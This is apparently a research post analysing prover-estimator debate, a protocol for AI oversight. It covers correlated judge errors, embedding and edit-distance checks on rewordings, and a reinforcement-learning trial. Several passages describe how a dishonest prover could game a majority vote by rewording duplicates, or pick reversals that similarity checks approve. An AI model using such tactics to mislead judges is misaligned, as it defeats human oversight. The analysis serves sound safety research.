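For weaker links, the standard formula for an effective sample size applies. If every pair of n items has an error correlation of c, the average of their answers is as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent items. Nine rewordings with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent questions. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number can never exceed 100, and a hundred items are worth about 50.

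The effective number describes how much an average varies, but the error rate of a majority vote also depends on how the failures coincide. Suppose nine rewordings each have a 10% chance of being wrong. In 80% of cases they are all right or all wrong together, and in the rest their errors are independent. The correlation between their errors is then 0.8, and the majority vote is wrong 8% of the time, compared with 0.09% if the errors were always independent.

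The post also uses Cantelli's inequality, a textbook bound based on an average and a variance, to set a ceiling on how often the vote can fail. A protocol could estimate the correlation from past debates and refuse to rely on a vote whose ceiling is too high. Contrary to the post, the ceiling isn't always attainable, and a blind spot that affects every item isn't the worst case. When errors are perfectly correlated and each item is wrong 10% of the time, the inequality gives a ceiling of 36%, but the vote fails only 10% of the time. If random groups of five out of nine items fail together instead, the vote can fail 18% of the time with the same error rate per item, even though the correlation is only 0.44. The refusal rule would still be safe, but it would turn away some reliable votes.

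The July 2026 version of the protocol no longer contains the voting construction. Its marginal definition of stability covers every pattern of linked errors, including groups of five, so it needs no independence assumption. But voting weakens the guarantee, which has to allow for the worst pattern. A single question has a ρ of 1, while a majority vote among n rewordings that should all get the same answer has a ρ of 2n/(n + 1) for odd n, which is 1.8 for nine rewordings and approaches 2 as n grows. In practice, voting may well still remove some of the judge's random errors.

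Rewordings cause a different problem when they are counted as separate subclaims. Suppose only two of the nine studies are favourable, so the claim that most are favourable is false. A dishonest prover describes each favourable study three times in different words and adds three of the unfavourable ones. Six of the nine subclaims are then true. The value of ρ is 3, as in the honest case, and the judge answers every leaf correctly, but the majority vote gives the wrong verdict.

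The aggregator is not valid here, because it can return the wrong verdict even when all the answers are right. To catch the trick, whoever checks the split has to notice that different descriptions refer to the same study. Nine subclaims make 36 pairs to compare, and a prover can hide a duplicate by describing a study once by its authors and once by its design.

Li and colleagues' lower bound counts rewordings as distinct leaf strings, so an "all" rule applied to nine rewordings of one true statement has a ρ of 9. The bound doesn't apply if the judge is known to give equivalent wordings the same answer, because one question would then settle the whole claim.

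### A trial with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran prover-estimator debate in ordinary language. They describe this as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with models trained by reinforcement learning. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a question was correct.

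The prover and the estimator started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and trained separately. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. They checked each leaf several times and took a majority vote, which was meant to reflect the stability requirement. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The estimator updated every round to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome. The prover updated every fifth round using the rewards it had earned, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

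Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, while random guessing would give 0.5. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Their Brier scores kept fluctuating, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest version took four days to train for 120 rounds.

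In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the leaf had no direct connection to that subclaim. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, and argue that it is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence is too limited to show that. A prover that learns in every fifth round of 100 gets only 20 updates, and the penalty keeps it close to where it started. They name the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether the incentives would work on capable models with enough training.

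The drifting subclaims are more informative. Guan and Hou classify them as a failure of stable decomposition, but there is an earlier problem. ρ describes how errors pass through a rule that links subclaims to a claim, and the sample debate had no sensible link between them. As they describe their setup, the judge's verdict on a leaf also determined the labels of the claims above it, whereas the theory combines the answers to all the subclaims. One favourable study doesn't show that most studies are favourable, and a leaf about something else is no evidence for the claims above it, so an estimator trained on these labels is partly learning noise.

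The repeated checks at the leaves could not fix this. Having the same models read the same sentence several times can average out random variation, but the models may all misunderstand it in the same way, and a correct verdict on a leaf does not help if the leaf is irrelevant. Guan and Hou found the rewards noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

They recommend testing the splits before any further reinforcement learning. A researcher would collect subclaims from an untrained model and measure how well each one fits its parent claim. They could compare the two claims' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning, or use a model that detects whether one statement follows from another. Only the splits that pass would be used in training. They also suggest replacing free-form subclaims with a few fixed types, such as quoting a passage or stating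 that one sentence contradicts another, each with required fields.

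## Can counting edits or comparing embeddings bound the shift?

Comparing embeddings, which Guan and Hou suggest as a test for subclaims, is one of two common ways to put a number on the difference between two texts. The other is counting edits. Either would solve the problem of wording if it came with a bounded-shift guarantee, which is a proof that some constant L satisfies

|J(t) − J(t′)| ≤ L × D(t, t′)

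for every pair of texts covered, where D is the distance. J always lies between 0 and 1, so a shift can never exceed 1. Wherever the right-hand side is 1 or more, the guarantee is true but useless.

### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements, counted in characters or words, that turns one into the other. Take the subclaim "Study 4 was sound and found that the drug reduced pain more than a placebo did." Inserting "no" before "more" reverses the finding, at a word distance of 1 and a character distance of 3, counting the space. Changing the ending to "a placebo reduced pain less than the drug did" keeps the meaning but replaces five words, so its word distance from the original is five times that of the reversal.

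Suppose 97% of careful judges say yes to the original and 3% say yes to the version with "no". The shift is 0.94 at a distance of one word, so L must be at least 0.94. For texts two or more words apart, the bound is then at least 1.88, which excludes nothing because a shift can't exceed 1. For texts one word apart, the bound allows a shift of at least 0.94, while the four-level debates described earlier, with a ρ of 3, can tolerate a shift of about 0.0012.

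More accurate judges make the problem worse. If judges are wrong at most a fraction e of the time about each of two texts, one true and one false, the shift between the texts is at least 1 − 2e. L can therefore be small only if judges hardly react to the word "no".

Restricting the guarantee to edits that leave "no", "not" and "never" alone also fails, because small changes add up. Let t₀, t₁, …, t_k be a chain of texts, each one allowed edit away from the one before, where every judge accepts t₀ and rejects t_k. J changes by 1 over the whole chain, so at least one edit must shift it by 1/k or more. L is therefore at least 1/k.

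A chain of one-word edits can turn any text into any other by replacing words one at a time and then adding or deleting whatever is left over. The chain needs at most as many edits as the longer text has words. The subclaim about study 4 has 16 words, so every false sentence of up to 16 words is within 16 edits of it. If judges are certain that the subclaim is true and the other sentence is false, at least one edit shifts J by at least 0.0625, about 50 times the limit for the four-level debate. To keep every edit within that limit, a chain from a text that everyone accepts to a text that everyone rejects would need at least 810 edits, so one of the two texts would need at least 810 words.

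A guarantee could reasonably leave out nonsense, which makes up most of the texts on such a chain, but some chains consist entirely of sensible sentences. "At least one of the nine studies was favourable" becomes "at least two", "at least three" and so on up to nine, changing a number word each time (and the verb once). If six studies are favourable, the claim becomes false between "six" and "seven", and for accurate judges the whole shift happens at that step. The figure of 1/k is the best case, in which the shift spreads evenly over the chain. The shift might spread almost evenly for a vague claim, such as "a drug that reduces pain by N points out of 100 works well". Even then, if judges reject the claim at 0 and accept it at 100, at least one of the hundred steps shifts J by at least 0.01.

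### Commas in law

A designer could also give some edits more weight than others, for example by counting the insertion of "no" as a thousand edits. The designer would then have to find edits that never matter and so can safely be given a low weight. Even changes to punctuation, the obvious candidate, can matter a great deal, as in legal disputes over a comma of the kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention.

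In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether a Maine dairy owed its delivery drivers overtime pay. The state's overtime law exempted people who handle perishable food in any of several ways. The list ended with "packing for shipment or distribution of" such food. The drivers distributed food but did not pack it. With a comma after "shipment", distribution would have been a separate exempt activity and the drivers would have lost, as both sides accepted. Without the comma, the phrase could mean packing for either shipment or distribution.

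Both readings had good arguments. The dairy pointed out that the drivers' reading left the list without an "or" before the last item, and that legislators were supposed to leave out commas in that position under Maine's drafting manual. The drivers replied that every other exempt activity had a name ending in "-ing", such as "canning" or "storing", but "distribution" did not. A magistrate judge and a district judge sided with the dairy. Three appeals judges found the text ambiguous and applied Maine's rule that unclear wage laws should favour workers. The dairy settled for $5 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Question of the Week*.

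Suppose the judges read this law, followed by the claim that it exempts the drivers. With the comma, J is close to 1. Without it, two judges out of five accepted the claim. This puts the shift at around 0.6 for a single character, though the estimate is crude because the three appeals judges decided together and the five weren't a random sample. The comma would have settled a disputed question, and a list of negating words would not catch that kind of shift.

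The drafters of the US tariff act of 1872 meant to exempt "Fruit plants, tropical and semi-tropical" when imported for cultivation. Someone copying the text moved the comma one word to the left, which produced "Fruit, plants tropical and semi-tropical" (Futility Closet, 2025). Importers argued that all tropical fruit was now exempt, and the Treasury eventually had to agree. The two edits, one deletion and one insertion, cost the government an estimated $1 million in revenue, or more than $40 million in current dollars by the ABA Journal's figure.

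A Canadian contract dispute shows a large shift in interpretation with no edit to the text. The cable company Rogers had a five-year contract, renewable for further five-year terms, to use utility poles for $9.60 each per year. A comma stood before the words allowing either party to end the contract on a year's notice. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2006), called the wording "clear and unambiguous" and ruled that, because of this comma, the right to give notice applied to the first five years as well as to the renewals. The other party could therefore end the contract at any time on a year's notice. Rogers then submitted the French version of the standard contract, which allowed termination only at the end of a term, and the CRTC (2007) reversed its reading. The English clause was the same in both decisions, and only the context, c in J(t, c), had changed.

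### What every guaranteeing distance has in common

Write S(t, t′) for the shift |J(t) − J(t′)|. S has the main properties of a distance. It is the same in both directions, it is zero between a text and itself, and the shift from t to t″ is never more than the shift from t to t′ plus the shift from t′ to t″. (Unlike an ordinary distance, it can also be zero between two different texts.)

A distance D carries a bounded-shift guarantee with constant L exactly when L × D is at least S for every pair covered, because the guarantee is simply the inequality S ≤ L × D. This leaves a designer little freedom. S itself carries the guarantee with L = 1, and any other distance that carries it must, once multiplied by its constant, be at least as large as S for every pair covered.

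D can stay above S either by following it closely, which requires information about how the judges answer, or by being large almost everywhere. In the extreme case, the distance between any two different texts is 1. The guarantee then holds with L = 1 for any judge, but it gives no information about any two different texts.

A distance chosen without any information about the judge can do no better than this extreme case, because the oracle in the debate proofs may be any function on strings. For any two different texts, some permitted oracle returns yes for the first and no for the second. A guarantee that covers all permitted oracles therefore needs L × D to be at least 1 for every such pair.

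Although real judges are not arbitrary functions, a designer's knowledge of how people read English is not enough to bound the shift, because J also depends on the facts. Suppose the first six of the nine studies are favourable. Changing "Study 4" to "Study 5" leaves a true claim true, so accurate judges hardly shift, but changing it to "Study 7" makes the claim false, and they shift by nearly 1. A program that computes distances without access to the studies can't distinguish these one-digit edits, so to be safe it has to treat both as large. Distances built from the judges' own probabilities avoid this problem, but computing them requires already knowing those probabilities.

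### The angle between two embeddings

An embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a text. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle is 16.3 degrees.

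Embedding models can place a sentence close to its opposite, even though they learn from meaning as well as spelling. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives a clinical example. The original instruction, about anyone with chest tightness, begins "Withhold the study drug", and the altered version begins "Administer the study drug". Their embeddings have a cosine of 0.9608, almost the same as the cosine of 0.96 between the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3).

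A high cosine between a text and its reversal does not by itself refute a guarantee, because L could be large enough to make up for the small angle. But if the reversal lies closer to the text than a paraphrase does, the guarantee cannot certify the paraphrase as safe. L times the distance to the reversal must be at least as large as the shift the reversal causes, which is nearly 1 for careful judges. The paraphrase is farther away, so its bound is larger still, and therefore also nearly 1 or more. This argument works for any distance measure, so every test in which a model ranks a negation against a paraphrase also tests the guarantee.

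Embedding models often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. In a long sentence about Fulbright scholarship funding from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models put the negation closer, and the ninth scored the two equally. Over a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent, eight recent models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average. In the other 23% of cases, any bound based on the cosine is useless for the paraphrase.

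One bad pair is enough to spoil the guarantee for many others, because the same L must hold for every pair. Frias tested a check from a working AI system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged a rewrite only if the cosine between the rewrite and the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it flagged none of them. The cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the rewrites that changed the meaning and from 0.869 to 0.993 for those that preserved it.

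The closest broken instruction was 1.4 degrees from its original, and the closest faithful one was 6.8 degrees from its original. Suppose a judge has to decide whether each instruction is the one the protocol requires. If the broken instruction at 1.4 degrees shifts J by more than about 0.21, L is large enough that the bound exceeds 1 for all 15 faithful rewrites. If distance is measured as 1 minus the cosine instead of the angle, a shift of about 0.04 is enough.

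Changing a number or weakening a requirement was harder to detect than negation. For each type of change, Frias computed how often a randomly chosen broken instruction scored as more different from its original than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance would give 50%. On two sets of texts, negations scored 43% and 44%, changes to a number or unit scored 16% and 7%, and weakening "must" to "should" scored 0% and 12.5%. The result for numbers is especially concerning for debates about evidence, because a subclaim about a drug may well depend on a dose or a percentage.

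Frias traces the pattern to how people write. A reversal usually changes a word or two, while a paraphrase changes most of the words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a complete rewrite with the same meaning shared only 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original, the two best models did much better, scoring the reversal as more different 79% to 90% of the time. There were only ten pairs of each kind, and one person labelled them. Still, the experiment indicates that these models do represent the difference between "withhold" and "administer", but that the cosine gives far more weight to the choice of words.

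*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that match texts to images. Adding "not" to a phrase moves its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in much the same direction whatever the phrase. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine between them is still about 0.95. A program trained to measure movement in that direction could detect the negation, but the angle between the vectors hardly reflects it.

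### Newer and larger models

Newer embedding models handle negation better than older ones, but the improvement is uneven. The recent models in Cao's comparison averaged 77%, while two older ones scored 73%. The difference was larger on a harder test, in which a model had to find the correct paraphrase among three candidates that mixed negations with antonyms. The older models scored 33%, the same as guessing, and the eight newer ones averaged 59%. An embedding model built on a language model with seven billion parameters scored 82%, but two others built on language models scored 59% and 55%.

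*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a wider range of changes. It used a method from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one element and turns the graph back into text. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" can become "The tiger bites the snake". A model passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would pass 50% of the time. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over 200 languages.

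| Model | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym | Broader term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE (2022) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Multilingual E5 large instruct (2024) | 94.5% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (2025) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| Jina v5 text small (2026) | 79.7% | 74.4% | 75.7% | 75.1% |

The newest models are not the best here. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores lower than LaBSE, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, though larger models do score higher within the Qwen3 family. The averages partly reflect how many languages each model has learned, since all the models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. The table therefore probably understates how well the newer models do in English. Michail and colleagues did not test changes of quantifier, such as from "all" to "some".

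Accuracy was about 15% lower on one dataset and 16% lower on another for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the alteration still affected only one sentence. This matters for debates because one way to fix the meaning of a leaf claim is to include its whole context in the string, and the longer the string, the less a reversed sentence inside it moves the embedding.

Scores learned from human preferences have the same weakness. *NegT2IBench* (2026) covers six similarity and reward scores of how well an image fits a description. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement between two rankings and 0 means none, the six ranged from 20.5 to 49.1 for descriptions with one positive requirement and from −22.2 to 20.7 for descriptions with one negated requirement. The benchmark also has models answer a question about each requirement in both positive and negated form. A model that understands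 the negation should change its answer every time. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the requirements, and the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7%.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports significant gains on negation tests after further training on negated and hedged sentences written by a language model. Cao instead left the models unchanged and gave more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation. With 200 training examples, this raised the eight models' average on the harder test from 59% to 74%.

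But a repair that works on one author's texts may fail on another's. Frias combined the cosine with a measure of word overlap, tuned the combination on one set of texts and tested it on two others. Its accuracy was 75% on the first and 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session; guessing would give 50%. A debate is more adversarial than either test, since the prover chooses the wording and can search for a reversal that leaves the distance small. Such reversals are rarer with newer models, but a guarantee would require that there be none.

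### Logical equivalence

A distance that measures logical difference instead of wording would be zero exactly when two sentences are logically equivalent. No algorithm can compute such a distance for first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements with "every", "some", "and" and "not", or for any richer language.

No algorithm can compute the proposed distance for every pair of sentences in first-order logic. The distance is zero exactly when two sentences are equivalent, so an algorithm that computed it could also decide whether any sentence is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its terms. It would measure the sentence's distance from one known to be valid, such as "everything is identical to itself". The sentence would be valid if the distance were zero and not valid otherwise. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm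 can decide validity for every first-order sentence.

Approximating the distance to any desired accuracy runs into the same problem. If the sentence is not valid, a sufficiently accurate estimate will eventually show that the distance is above zero, and if it is valid, a systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find one. Running the two searches side by side would therefore also decide validity.

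The result is a weaker obstacle than it may appear, because even a perfect test of equivalence wouldn't guarantee a bounded shift. Given the rules of arithmetic, "2,027 × 3,001 = 6,083,027" is equivalent to "1 = 1", so the distance between them would be zero. The guarantee would then require exactly as many judges to accept the first as the second, but without a calculator, fewer judges will accept the first. Equivalence isn't necessary for a small shift either, since two sentences about unrelated facts can both have a J of 0.99.

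Even though equivalence is undecidable, a program can also recognise some equivalent pairs and cautiously treat all the rest as far apart. It can search for a proof of equivalence for one minute and then give up. It can restrict itself to a simpler language, such as sentences built from basic statements with only "and", "or" and "not". A table of all the combinations of true and false then settles every case, but 20 basic statements need about a million rows. Or it can accept only rewrites from a fixed list, such as exchanging "A reduced pain more than B" for "B reduced pain less than A".

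Each of these methods establishes that the meaning is the same, but someone still has to measure how the judges react. Suppose experiments support the assumption that exchanging A and B never shifts J by more than 0.02. We could then define a distance that is 0.02 for texts that differ by one exchange, 0.04 for texts that differ by two, and so on up to a maximum of 1. Every other pair of different texts would also be at a distance of 1. With L = 1, this distance bounds the shift in J as long as the assumption holds. It is small for the rearranged sentence about study 4 and 1 for the version with "no". It is also 1 for a version that merely replaces "reduced pain" with "relieved pain", until someone adds that change to the list and tests it.

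## Is there any distance that does guarantee a bounded shift?

The probability that exactly one of the two claims is true is a distance that guarantees a bounded shift, provided the judge's probabilities are coherent. Coherent probabilities follow the ordinary rules of probability. In particular, if several possibilities exclude one another and cover every case, their probabilities add up to 1, which *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) treats as a fundamental principle.

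Write P(A) for the probability that a judge gives to claim A. For any two claims A and B there are four cases: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Therefore

P(A) − P(B) = [P(both) + P(only A)] − [P(both) + P(only B)] = P(only A) − P(only B),

and the size of this difference can't exceed P(only A) + P(only B), which is the probability that exactly one of the claims is true. The guarantee holds for every pair of claims, with L = 1.

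Suppose a judge is 83% sure of the subclaim "Study 4 was sound and found that the drug reduced pain more than a placebo did", and 95% sure that the study was sound. The table compares this subclaim with three edited versions.

| Edited wording | Both true | Only the original true | Only the edited version true | Neither true | Distance | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relieved pain in more patients than a placebo did" | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
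| "reduced pain no more than a placebo did" | 0 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| "Study 5" in place of "Study 4" | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0 |

The first edit replaces the average amount of pain relief with the number of patients helped. The two measures usually agree, but a few patients with very large improvements can raise the average on their own. Inserting "no" makes the claim incompatible with the original, so the distance is close to 1. For study 5, the judge is assumed to have the same opinion of both studies and to treat their results as independent. The shift is then zero although the distance is 0.28, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large shift.

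The rearranged version, "a placebo reduced pain less than the drug did", is at distance 0 from the original because the two are true in exactly the same cases. Unlike counting words, this distance puts the rearrangement closer to the original than the reversal is.

This distance also obeys the triangle inequality. Whenever exactly one of the claims A and C is true, any third claim B must differ in truth value from A or from C. The distance from A to C is therefore at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The philosopher David Miller (1977) used the same construction for whole theories. His distance is the statement "exactly one of these theories is true", and his triangle inequality is a logical implication that doesn't depend on assigning probabilities.

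### Near-entailment in both directions

A entails B if B is true in every case in which A is true. P(only A) is the probability of a case that breaks this entailment, and P(only B) is the probability of a case that breaks the reverse one, so the distance is small when each nearly entails the other. The shift can't exceed the larger of these two probabilities, which is 0.03 for the first edit in the table.

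Programs that test for entailment already exist. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes the task, known as natural language inference, as sorting pairs of sentences into entailment, contradiction and neutral. *BALAR* (2026) uses a language model to test a proposed answer and the correct answer for entailment in both directions. It treats them as equivalent if neither direction is a contradiction and at least one is an entailment. This rule suits its purpose of accepting answers that leave out minor details, but it is too lenient to guarantee a bounded shift. The original subclaim entails "Study 4 was sound", so the rule would accept that replacement, and the judge in the example would shift from 0.83 to 0.95. A label is also much coarser than a probability, since "entailment" may mean that exceptions have a probability of 0.03 or of 0.0003.

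Tests of logical reasoning give a rough idea of how often such checkers would be wrong. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 answered 85–87% of questions correctly on the FOLIO benchmark and 70–72% on Multi-LogiEval. When they answered "true" or "false" instead of "uncertain", they were right 94–98% of the time. Seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on one part of *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese logic benchmark. The questions in these tests are about what follows from a set of premises, so error rates for pairs of rewordings may differ. Even newer models may also do better.

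The direction of a checker's errors also matters. Missing an equivalence wastes effort by rejecting a harmless rewording, but finding one where there is none lets a change of meaning through. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) found that 64.4% of the wrong answers on five benchmarks were "unknown" where the premises settled the question. Errors of this kind are mostly harmless here. But *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), which tested whether models can tell if two computer programs do the same thing, found that the more common error varies by model. Llama models tended to answer "not equivalent", and a small Mistral model "equivalent". OpenAI's o4-mini did well on artificially altered programs but much worse on programs that people had written independently. A checker that handles one-word edits well may likewise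 fail on complete rewrites.

A designer also cannot measure a checker's error rate once and treat it as a constant. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that accuracy on a fixed test of applying rules changed with the model version, the test software and the format of the prompt.

Suppose a checker is wrong about 2% of the rewordings it approves. Each wrong approval can let through a shift of up to 1, so the average shift could be as high as 0.02. That is about 16 times what a four-level debate with a ρ of 3 can tolerate, and a prover that searches for the checker's mistakes would raise the average further.

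### Chains of rewordings

Small distances add up over a series of edits. Suppose a debater lowers "reduced pain by at least 20 points" to "at least 10 points" one point at a time, and each step raises the judge's probability by 0.03. A checker that tolerates shifts of up to 0.03 would approve every step, but the total shift would be 0.30. Comparing the last wording with the first would reveal the total shift, but the checker may be less reliable on texts that differ so much.

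The checker's errors also add up, by a general rule about valid arguments. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved the rule in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965), and Patrick Suppes published a proof a year later.

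The bound on the shift comes from applying this rule to two premises, A and "if A is true, so is B", which together imply B. The second premise is read here as false only when A is true and B is false, so its uncertainty is P(only A). B's uncertainty can therefore exceed A's by at most P(only A).

A checker has to approve nine links in a chain of ten wordings, and the conclusion that all ten mean the same depends on every link. If each approval has an uncertainty of 0.02, the conclusion can have an uncertainty of up to 0.18. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that extra premises can lower this bound. They consider n things, with a premise for every pair stating that the two are identical. If each premise has an uncertainty of at most ε, the conclusion that all n are identical has an uncertainty of at most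 nε/2. Checking all 45 pairs of the ten wordings therefore lowers the bound from 0.18 to 0.10.

That is a modest gain for five times as many checks, because the bound allows for the worst pattern of linked errors. The gain would be much larger if errors were independent. Adams and Levine calculate that, if all groupings of ten items are equally likely beforehand, 45 independent reports of identity, each with a two-thirds chance of being correct, leave an uncertainty of no more than 0.02. But errors are unlikely to be independent if the same model makes all 45 comparisons.

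### Premises that matter less

Adams and Levine mainly study arguments whose conclusions still follow without some of the premises. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer, so it is unsafe even if each answer is probably right, whereas "At least 600 are Democrats" doesn't depend on any single answer.

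An essential set is a set of premises whose removal leaves the conclusion unsupported. The weight of a premise is 1 divided by the size of the smallest essential set it belongs to, or 0 if the argument never needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) calls this weight the premise's degree of essentialness. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, each multiplied by its weight.

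Here is an example with four premises:

- Study 4 was sound (uncertainty 0.05).
- Patients on the drug reported less pain than patients on the placebo (0.10).
- Patients on the drug asked for fewer extra painkillers (0.10).
- A well-known journal published the study (0.20).

The conclusion is that the study was sound and at least one of the two measures favoured the drug. Adding the unweighted uncertainties gives a bound of 0.45. The journal is irrelevant to the conclusion, so its weight is 0. The conclusion needs only one of the two measures, so each has a weight of 1/2. The weighted bound is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.15.

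These weights don't always give the best bound. Suppose someone rewords the premise about extra painkillers so badly that its uncertainty rises to 0.50. The weighted sum rises to 0.35, but the conclusion still follows from the first two premises alone, so its uncertainty is at most 0.15. A bad rewording of a redundant premise may therefore do no harm. Adams and Levine find the conclusion's exact maximum uncertainty with a linear program that chooses the best weights for the given uncertainties.

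### Where this agrees with fractional block sensitivity

That program is closely related to the linear program for ρ. Take as premises the statements that each answer to a subclaim is correct, and as the conclusion the statement that the verdict is correct. If every combination of right and wrong answers is possible, the smallest essential sets are exactly the smallest sensitive blocks, meaning those that contain no smaller one. The weights in the two dual problems then have to meet the same conditions. (Fractional block sensitivity also has a condition for each larger block, but a block that contains a smaller one meets its condition automatically.)

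If every premise also has the same limit ε on its uncertainty, the two programs have the same optimum. The greatest possible uncertainty of the conclusion is ρε, or 1 if ρε is larger than 1. Adams and Levine's formula for the conclusion "more than a of the n premises are true" gives

ε / (1 − a/n).

With six favourable studies, a majority of nine needs more than four of them, so the result is ε / (1 − 4/6), or 3ε. This matches the ρ of 3 found earlier. When every premise is needed, a is n − 1 and the formula gives nε, the same as for an "all" aggregator. Li and colleagues derive their dual from query complexity instead, and note that it is essentially a quantity Aaronson defined in 2008 for randomized proof checking.

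The 1975 program is more general in two ways. Each premise can have its own limit, which is useful when some subclaims have clearer wordings than others. The program also accounts for logical connections between premises, whereas fractional block sensitivity treats every combination of answers as possible.

With the ten wordings, an aggregator that requires a yes to all 45 comparisons has a ρ of 45, because a single no changes the verdict. Adams and Levine's bound is only 5ε, because the comparisons are logically connected. If wordings 1 and 2 differ in meaning, wording 3 must differ from at least one of them, so one comparison can't be the only false one. A debate designer can get the same benefit by changing the aggregator to accept any set of yes answers that connects all ten wordings. Separating one wording from the rest then takes nine wrong answers, so ρ falls to 5.

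### A judge who is not coherent

The guarantee depends on the judge being coherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the rules of probability require logically equivalent sentences to have equal probability, so replacing a claim with an equivalent one can't change a coherent judge's probability. But according to support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and they can assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

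Even with coherent judges, the bound applies to their degrees of belief, whereas J is computed from their yes-or-no answers. Suppose every judge answers yes when a claim seems more likely true than false. A rewording that lowers each judge's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 would then lower J from 1 to 0. Asking judges for probabilities and averaging them would avoid this jump.

We could also define the distance as the share of judges who would answer the two texts differently. The same two-line proof shows that J can't shift by more than this share, even if the judges are incoherent. But measuring the share means asking the same people about both texts, which also gives the experimenter the shift itself.

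### The circularity objection

Computing the probability that exactly one claim is true raises a similar problem. Someone who could fill in the whole table for two wordings could read P(A) and P(B) from it and would not need a distance. In a debate, the estimator and the judge are supposed to supply those two probabilities.

Sometimes, though, the gap between two claims is easier to estimate than either claim. A statistician who knows nothing about this drug might still know that average pain relief and the number of patients helped disagree in about one trial in 20. That would give a distance of 0.05 for a typical trial, but it would not protect against a dishonest prover who picks a trial in which the two measures disagree.

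A designer could also replace the judge's probabilities with a fixed measure of the possible cases. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) uses such a measure for a formal language whose statements describe how a system behaves over time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". The distance between two specifications is the measure of the set of behaviours that satisfy exactly one of them. For ordinary statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", the simplest measure of a set of cases is its share of the rows in a truth table.

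Such a distance can be computed without a judge, but with L = 1 it no longer bounds the judge's shift. "All nine studies are favourable" is true in only one of the 512 truth-table rows for nine studies, so its distance from a claim that is false in every row, such as "1 = 2", is 1/512, or about 0.002. A judge who is 99% sure of each study, and treats them as independent, gives the first claim a probability of 0.91 and the second 0.

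The guarantee holds again, with a larger constant, if the judge never gives any set of cases a probability more than M times its measure, because L can then equal M. In this example M is 468, which makes the bound 0.91. Learning more about the studies tends to concentrate the judge's probability on fewer rows, which raises M. A fixed measure therefore works best for judges who know little about the subject.

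### Restricting the language

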